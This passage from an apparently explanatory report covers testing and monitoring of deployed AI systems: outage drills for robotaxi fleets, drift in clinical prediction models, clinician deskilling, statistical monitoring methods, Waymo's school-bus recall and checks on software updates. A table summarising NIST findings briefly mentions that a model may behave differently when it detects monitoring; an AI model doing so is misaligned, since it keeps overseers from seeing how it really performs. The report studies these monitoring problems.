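After the blackout, Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco wants the state to require such drills, along with emergency plans scaled to each fleet as it grows. Waymo replied in its January filing that the commission's proceeding didn't need to address any safety or reliability issues from the blackout, because the company had already identified improvements. Those improvements deal mainly with dark traffic signals. The city has the stronger argument about events nobody has rehearsed, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and cuts phone service as well as power.

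A drill for a regional outage can start as a tabletop exercise, in which company and city staff talk through an invented emergency hour by hour. This is cheap and can reveal an unanswered phone line or a decision that nobody has the authority to make. It can't show what the cars would do, so the company can also simulate the whole fleet on a map of the city, with signals dark, depots closed and remote staff answering the simulated requests. The company can then run a smaller exercise with real cars on closed streets to check whether the simulation was realistic. The team should measure how long it takes to notice the problem, suspend service, clear the traffic lanes and answer an emergency dispatcher.

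The second kind of test cuts every copy off from a shared supplier at once. Fault injection on one car shows whether that car can cope without its mobile connection. A fleet test also shows whether hundreds of cars try to park in the same few places, and whether they overload the servers by all reporting back when the connection returns. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over, if they can't contact remote staff in time. A simultaneous test would show how well those designs work. In China, a draft mandatory standard requires automated vehicles to handle lost communication or failed remote assistance by themselves, according to 数智研究社.

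A hospital or utility can run a similar test by switching off an AI service for one quiet shift, with the supplier's agreement and extra staff present. The test should include the backup supplier, in case both depend on the same cloud company. If staff can no longer do the work by hand, it is better to find out during a planned test than during a real outage.

The third safeguard is a limit on growth. In the hypothetical fleet, five staff could support only 100 vehicles through a surge of three requests per vehicle per hour. If a better blackout mode cut the surge to 0.5 requests, they could support 600. A regulator could cap the fleet at the number of vehicles the company's latest load test supports and require a new test before each increase. However, if the cars are safer than human drivers, slower growth would mean some injuries that a larger fleet would have prevented.

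China's response to the Wuhan outage was much blunter. Regulators suspended new permits for automated vehicles. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the halt was nationwide, so it also held back companies that had had no outage. Regulators later resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan in August, after about four months.

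A limit can also be temporary. Waymo tracked a storm before it flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). It paused the service at about 11 am. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), but fewer were on the road than on a normal day. Waymo would have no such warning of an earthquake, so it would have to clear its full fleet from the streets.

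## Detecting decline during long use

An AI system can get worse so gradually that people keep trusting it for years. The usual cause is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers. Drift can develop after the first day of use, so it can affect even a system that passed every test at its own site.

### How performance worsens

The EuroSCORE model predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how it performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

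| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The inputs changed because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the predicted risk. The relation between inputs and outcomes also changed. Patients of a given age and condition became more likely to survive, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. EuroSCORE overstated the risk by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 by the end. A surgeon who took its figures literally might have turned away patients with a good chance of surviving.

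EuroSCORE's ranking of patients held up, with no steady decline in its AUC. The same was true of models that predicted kidney injury at American veterans' hospitals. Researchers built them on data from 2003 and followed them to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the true rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Validation is not enough* reports this pattern in several clinical systems, where calibration worsened well before the AUC did. A hospital that tracks only the AUC could easily miss the worsening calibration.

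Some models decline little over time, and decline can be concentrated in a short period. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) states that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years. But in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong data from 2008 still had an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. That test measured only how well the models ranked patients, so it could have missed a problem like EuroSCORE's. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed an emergency department model through six years of records and found most of the decline between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

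Retraining can limit a model's decline. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the error in its daily bed forecast rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the forecast error in 2024 was 1.8. Over the whole period, monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly, and it requires less revalidation because there are fewer retrained versions to check.

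New equipment can suddenly make a model less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, sex and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on clues such as which scanner was used, and a hospital could remove those clues at once by buying new machines. The study didn't track a hospital that did so. The closest measured case is the Toronto kidney model, whose AUC fell to 0.50 after the image format and the mix of patients changed.

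*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* points out that a new coding standard can change the inputs and the recorded outcomes at the same time. For example, if a hospital starts coding milder infections as sepsis, its sepsis alarm may appear to miss more cases even though nothing has changed for patients.

Users change as well. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that people keep adapting what they ask a model and what they expect from it as they gain experience. Test questions from the first month of use may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model performs in the second year.

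### Whether staff lose skill

Staff may also get worse at working without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations from the three months before the AI's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence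 interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than on AI-free days but no better than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare days with and without AI will overstate its benefit.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years'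 experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which would also happen if those centres had an unusually good quarter followed by an ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear decline in how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

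| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies may be consistent. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden one.

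*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. That evidence is enough to justify checking for skill loss. A hospital can record its doctors' detection rate before it introduces AI, then schedule some days without AI and compare the two rates.

### What to monitor

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
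|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | The same day | Errors on inputs that look normal |
| Expert review of a random sample | Days or weeks later | Rare errors, and those the experts also overlook |
| Outcomes and calibration | Days to years later | Recent decline |
| Complaints and incident reports | Unpredictable | Harm that nobody recognises or reports |

Monitoring input statistics is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose 5% of patients usually lack a certain blood test when a model scores them. Out of 1,000 patients, about 50 would lack it, and chance typically shifts that count by about 7. If 100 out of 1,000 lack the test one day, something has probably changed in the laboratory or its computer link. *Validation is not enough* found that missing and late data often preceded worsening calibration and were more closely associated with it than changes in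 the patient population were.

To check calibration, a team adds up the predicted risks and compares the total with the number of events that occurred. If 1,000 surgical patients have an average predicted risk of death of 5.6%, the team should expect about 56 deaths. If 41 die, the gap of 15 is about twice the typical chance variation and worth investigating. The team should also check high-risk and low-risk patients separately, because overestimates in one group can cancel underestimates in the other.

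Some outcomes become known too late to be much help. A missed breast cancer may take two years to appear, so experts also need to review recent cases. The sample should be random and include cases the system did not flag, since any illnesses it missed will be among them.

If another AI does the reviewing, that AI can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the AI judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Because the cases stay the same, a change in scores means the judge has changed. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still accurate for current patients, so clinicians should review new cases too.

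Complaints and ratings come only from people who choose to give them. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), users at a hospital rated only 14.9% of the AI's reports over 13 weeks, and 78% of those ratings were positive. Since nobody rated the other 85%, the true share of satisfactory reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. An expert in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, tells agencies to look for missing data too, such as groups of people who aren't using the system.

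### How quickly a review can detect more errors

Suppose a system normally makes errors in 1% of cases, and the rate doubles to 2%. Experts review 500 random cases a month, and the team investigates if they find at least 10 errors. At the normal rate, they find five errors on average and reach 10 by chance in about 3% of months. After the rate doubles, they find 10 on average, so each month's review has only a 54% chance of triggering an investigation.

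| Cases in a batch | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 errors | 3% of batches | 54% |
| 2,000 | 30 errors | 2% of batches | 96% |

The larger batch is far more reliable, but at 500 cases a month it takes four months to collect. Four separate monthly batches would also have a 96% chance of at least one alarm, possibly in the first month. The drawback is a 12% chance of at least one false alarm over four months when nothing has changed.

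A control chart shows such results over time. The engineer Walter Shewhart developed it at the Bell telephone company in the 1920s. The team plots each batch's error rate and investigates any that falls outside these limits:

> p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of cases in a batch. With p = 1% and n = 500, the upper limit is 2.3%, so the alarm sounds at 12 errors. About 0.5% of batches give a false alarm, but a batch has only a 30% chance of catching a doubling of the error rate. The chart is better at detecting large, sudden changes. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the next full batch would almost certainly exceed the limit.

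A basic control chart judges each batch separately, so several slightly bad months in a row may never trigger it. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score instead:

> Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

S starts at zero, and t counts the reviewed cases. If case t is an error, w is ln(p₁/p₀), where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the rate the team wants to detect. If the case is correct, w is ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 2%, each error adds 0.693 to S and each correct case subtracts 0.0102. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold set in advance.

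Suppose the first case is an error, which takes the score to 0.69. Thirty correct cases bring it down to 0.39, and another error raises it to 1.08. About 68 correct cases cancel one error. At the normal rate, errors come about 100 cases apart, and the score keeps returning to zero. After the error rate doubles, they come about 50 cases apart, so the score tends to climb. The score can't go below zero, so years of good results can't offset a later decline.

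With a threshold of 3.75, the test gives a false alarm about once in 16,000 cases, as often as the batches of 500 with an alarm at 10. It catches the doubling after about 800 cases on average, compared with about 950 for the batches. With a threshold of 5.4, it gives a false alarm about once in 90,000 cases, about as often as the batches of 2,000. The advantage is larger here, since the test catches the doubling after about 1,200 cases instead of 2,000.

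At a rate of 500 a month, reviewing 800 cases still takes about seven weeks. If the system handles 100,000 cases a month, it will make about 1,600 additional errors in that time. The number of reviews should therefore grow with the amount of use.

### When a successful alarm looks wrong

A working alarm can appear to fail when treatment prevents the outcome it predicted. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses 10 others who would. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent deterioration in 20 of the 40.

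| | If nobody acts on the alarm | If staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Deteriorating patients the alarm had flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The alarm looks worse by both measures, although it has helped 20 patients. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

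Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem and point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a heart attack tool called T-MACS, predicts that using the tool will reduce its accuracy. The argument is sound, but Van Calster and colleagues give measured examples only for the other kinds of drift. The bias can also go the other way and make an alarm look more accurate than it is, as may have happened in the study of Epic's second version.

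A hospital can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each flag and when they did it. Clinicians can then judge whether the flag was reasonable given the information available at the time, instead of judging it only by the patient's outcome. The clearest evidence would come from hiding the flag for a small random share of patients, but that is ethical only if doctors don't know whether acting on it helps.

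### Why activity logs may not measure quality

Most systems automatically record how often people use them, accept their suggestions or report incidents. Lin and colleagues argue that such records can be accurate and still fail to support a claim about performance. A fall in incident reports, for example, may only mean that people are using the system less. Suppose a hospital receives 40 reports in a month with 20,000 cases, and 20 in a later month with 8,000. The number of reports has halved, but the rate has risen from 2 to 2.5 per 1,000 cases.

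The rate per case can change even when the system's quality hasn't. If the hospital moves the system from routine patients to the intensive care unit, the rate may rise because the cases are harder. If the hospital introduces a longer reporting form, the rate may fall because staff stop filling it in. California changed its reporting rules for automated vehicles, so anyone comparing figures from before and after has to allow for the change. Before treating a trend as a change in quality, a team should check whether the amount of use, the mix of cases or the way people record events has changed.

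Lin and colleagues make a conceptual argument and examine only automated driving in detail, so they can't show how often hospitals or power companies draw wrong conclusions from logs. They don't dismiss logs, which are valuable for finding faults. For example, a log entry can prove that a system gave a patient's dose in the wrong units, although even a large number of entries can't show that its advice is getting better.

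### What NIST and the FDA have found so far

Methods for monitoring AI are still immature. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. Each of its six categories of monitoring has its own difficulties:

| What to monitor | An example of what is difficult or missing |
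|---|---|
| Whether the system still works | Correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable |
| Infrastructure | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| How people use the system | There is little research on how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Legal compliance | Few organisations track whether users break the terms of service |
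| Large-scale effects | Incident reports can miss small harms spread over thousands of people |

Some problems affect every category. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and companies have little incentive to share information about incidents. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and detailed logs can invade users' privacy. Participants didn't agree on who should do the monitoring or how often. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

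Rao and colleagues collected opinions without measuring how common or serious each problem is. The lack of standards is less of an obstacle for a sepsis alarm than for a general chatbot, because a hospital can define the alarm's errors and count them.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how companies and hospitals measure the safety and effectiveness of AI medical devices in use. It also asked which data they rely on, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, what triggers a closer investigation, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The agency was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use on a large scale.

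The FDA's request was not draft guidance and created no new duties. In it, the FDA acknowledged that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA did not say how many authorised devices have published follow-up results, so a hospital choosing one should ask the maker how the device has performed in use and how that performance has changed since release.

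## Checking updates and repairs

When a team changes a system to fix a fault found in monitoring, its existing evidence is about the old version. If Waymo had spread its 271.3 million rider-only miles evenly over 50 software releases, each release would have driven about 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would average about one serious crash over that distance, so a release with no serious crashes would prove very little. The 95% reduction is therefore an average over many versions and doesn't show how safe the latest one is.

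### Four ways to test a new version

| Approach | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every test | The old cases still resemble real use | It is slow, and developers gradually tune the system to cases they reuse |
| Test the changed part, plus a fixed regression set | Engineers know what the change can affect | It can miss effects elsewhere in the system |
| Run the old and new versions side by side | Both versions receive the same inputs | It can't show how the new version's decisions would change events |
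| Argue from the old record | The new version is at least as safe as the old one | That may be the very thing in doubt |

A regression set is a collection of cases that every new version must handle correctly. Teams usually add a case each time they repair a fault, so the set is good at catching old faults that return but much worse at catching new ones.

Side-by-side comparison shows which cases changed, as well as whether the average did. Suppose a hospital runs two versions of a scan-reading program on the same 10,000 scans:

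| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,400 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 |

Suppose a hospital tests the old and new versions of an AI system on the same scans, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Before switching, the hospital should look at the 100 scans that the new version got wrong and the old one got right. If most of them came from one type of scanner, the update would be bad for patients scanned on it. Using the same scans for both versions also saves work, because with separate sets the hospital would need nearly three times as many scans per version to measure the difference as precisely.

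Arguing from the old version's record takes the least work, but a small doubt about the update can undermine the argument. Suppose the record supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but there is a 2% chance that the update introduced a fault that causes failure in 1 case out of 100. That possibility alone adds 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, to the expected failure rate, which is twice the 1 in 10,000 limit. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the old record with such a doubt, but someone still has to justify the 2% figure.

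### How an update made Waymo's cars pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too soon. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. The fault appeared in a different part of the software from the one the engineers had changed, and that part had worked acceptably until then. A regression set covering only prediction could easily have missed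 the fault, as could a school-bus test that ended as soon as the car stopped.

Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced a rising number of such events to the fault. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated the update and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall, which it filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles that had run software from the August release until the November one. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

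NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

### What happened after the repair

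The best outside record comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November its lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of these came after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

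Those five incidents don't show that the repair failed, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The district's videos ran only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish installing the update until the 17th. NHTSA later asked for the software version in each incident, which would show whether the car had been updated.

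The next violation is harder to explain because it happened on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its school buses were running, just over eight hours a day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined.

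By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. If schools were open for about five and a half weeks between the repair and that count, the autumn rate would have produced about eight more violations, but there were only five. Even if the repair had changed nothing, there would be five or fewer about 19% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement or with none, and they aren't adjusted for any change in how many Waymo cars were driving in Austin.

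The immediate cause of the 12 January violation was a wrong answer from a remote assistant, not the recalled fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the violation in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Even a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented the violation, and the driving software would have passed a test that automatically supplied the right answer.

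Five human drivers passed the same bus. Austin records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 in a school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week in the autumn was about 0.8% of that, so its cars did worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Nobody has published that share. Even a favourable comparison might not satisfy a school district, since the law requires every driver to stop every time.

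On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

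Because a majority of the incidents came after the November update, the update did not end the problem. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, but the majority alone cannot settle this, since NHTSA has kept the total confidential and the periods before and after the repair differ in length. If there were 40 incidents, with 15 in the two months when most cars had the faulty software and 25 in the eight school months afterwards, most would have come after the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 7.5 to about 3. Because the fleet grew, the fall in incidents per encounter could be even larger.

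Waymo's reply is also incomplete evidence. Austin's schools were probably open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At the autumn 2025 rate, they would have recorded about 30 violations in that time, so a true count of zero would mean that the cars had improved a great deal. But a car is cited only if somebody records it and issues a ticket, and most school buses outside Austin may not have cameras. The improvement could also have come from changes made after the November repair, which would mean that the repair was inadequate and Waymo has since fixed the problem.

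### How many encounters a repair needs

The figure missing from this whole story is the number of times that Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for it in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with every relevant test and design change. With that number, the rule of three gives the size of test that a repair needs:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Encounters with no violation | At 500 encounters per school day | At 25 per school day |
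|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 | 6 days | 120 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 1,200 days |

The daily figures are invented. A large fleet could check the weaker claim in about a week, but a small fleet in one city would need more than six school years to check the stronger one. A few days without a violation after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked. If the old fault appeared in 1 encounter out of 500, unrepaired cars would still have an 82% chance of completing the next 100 encounters without a violation.

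The test also needs enough encounters of each kind. These include meeting a bus on the far side of an undivided road, approaching one from a side street, as in Atlanta, and encounters in which the car requests help from remote staff. If only 300 of the 3,000 encounters involved remote staff, the violation rate in those could still be 1 in 100.

The car's own logs may also be incomplete. If the software mistakes a school bus for a delivery van, it may record neither an encounter nor a violation. The company could compare its logs with video from buses that have cameras and count the encounters missing from the logs.

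### Staged encounters and replay

In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said Waymo's cars had "another two or three violations" afterwards.

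Waymo described the session as joint data collection on light patterns and conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, so it would be unfair to call it a failed test of the repair. It also couldn't have been a large test. Even if each car had met a bus every five minutes, there would have been only 96 encounters, and seeing no violations in 96 encounters would be compatible with a violation rate of 3%.

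Staged encounters are most useful for conditions that rarely occur together on the road, such as low sun behind a bus with one broken light. Testers can repeat an encounter, changing only one thing at a time. But a test in an empty car park leaves out most of what seems to have mattered in Austin. The recalled fault arose when a car calculated that it was in another vehicle's way, and in January other traffic was streaming past the bus while a remote assistant decided how to answer. A better staged test would include impatient drivers behind the car, a bus that waits for several minutes, and real remote staff who don't know that it is a test.

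Replay lets the team run the new software on recordings of the original violations. If the repaired software still drives on in any of them, the repair isn't ready. Passing is less conclusive than failing, because engineers designed the repair with those events in mind. They should hold back some recordings for testing, and should also replay thousands of ordinary encounters to look for unwanted side effects. For example, a car that has learned to stay stopped near a flashing bus might now also stay stopped in front of an ambulance, which the older features were meant to prevent.

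If the repaired car waits 40 seconds longer than the old one did, a simulator has to estimate what the bus, the children and the traffic behind would have done in that time. Replay also covers only situations the fleet has encountered, and it won't include a mistaken answer from remote staff unless someone adds one.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Waymo could install its repair first and file the recall afterwards. But a company that sells a medical device in the US normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that change every few years, but it discourages companies from retraining a model that is slowly getting worse.

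Congress created another route in December 2022. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plans are voluntary, and they have three parts:

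- a description of the specific changes that the company intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set criteria and releasing it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other

For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients. The protocol could require the new version to flag at least 80% of septic visits in a fresh test set and to do no worse than the current version in any age group. If the retrained model failed either requirement, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The plan could also let the company adjust the alarm's threshold for each hospital. It generally couldn't cover a change of intended use, such as extending an adult alarm to children.

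Under this approach, a company must set its pass marks before it sees the results, which many teams fail to do. The main weakness is that the company itself judges whether each update has passed. Small losses can also add up across updates. If a plan lets each version catch one percentage point fewer cases than the last, five updates could lower an alarm's detection rate from 80% to 75% without breaking a rule. The company can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the FDA authorised, as well as with the previous one. Similarly, a competitor that cites an existing device as its baseline must by law use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

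A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw. It would suit the slow drift of a risk model much better than a fault like the one in Waymo's August release, because nobody could have described the repair for that fault in advance.

### When a vendor replaces the model

A hospital that builds a tool on another company's language model may not control when the model changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that when GPT-4 was asked whether numbers were prime, its accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. GPT-4 got worse partly because the June version less often followed instructions to reason step by step. An update could therefore stop a customer's tested instructions from working, even if the new model was better in other ways.

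Those models are long out of date, but customers still face the same risk. The first protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest one. This keeps the model the same until the vendor retires that version. The vendor may still change other parts of the system, such as its safety filters or search tool, so the customer should also run a set of standard cases every day and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

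The second protection is notice, and the customer should work out how much it needs before signing the contract. Tuttle and colleagues took eleven weeks of silent running to collect about 1,000 stays with sepsis. A hospital that needed a test of that length couldn't finish it within 60 days' notice, and would have to choose between using an untested model and switching the tool off.

The third is rollback, which means returning to the earlier version if the new one does badly. The hospital has to agree in advance who can order a rollback and what result will trigger it. It should also rehearse the switch, because the old version may be unable to read records the new one has saved. Rollback also brings back every fault the update repaired. It can't undo an order an agent has already sent to the pharmacy, and it is impossible once the vendor has withdrawn the old model. For a critical operation,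 the last fallback therefore has to be something the hospital controls, such as a second model it has already tested or staff who can still do the work by hand.

### Fast repairs and lost evidence

A team that insisted on full evidence before releasing any repair would leave known faults in use. Suppose a fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day and illegally passes 1 in 500. Waiting 60 school days to show that the repaired software has a rate below 1 in 10,000 would allow about 60 more illegal passes. Waiting would be safer only if the repaired software were worse than the faulty version. Waymo was right to move quickly, and it did, updating the last car 18 days after the decision. But in early December it had far too little evidence to treat the problem as solved.

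A company can also narrow the operating conditions while it collects that evidence. Waymo did this in spring 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. While engineers worked on the software, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had this interim remedy by 20 April. Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents. Austin's request would have had greater drawbacks, because it covered both rush hours across a whole city, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes. Waymo could have offered something narrower, such as keeping its cars off streets with bus stops when buses were due.

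How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what the team changed. A repair that only makes a car wait longer behind a school bus leaves most of its record at junctions relevant, while replacing the language model in a hospital's assistant leaves very little of the earlier evidence relevant. Teams can track this by recording the software version with every mile or patient and marking which claims in the safety case depend on each component. Nearly everything a driverless car does depends on predicting what other road users will do, so by this reasoning Waymo's August 2025 release needed one of the widest retests of any update the company could have made.
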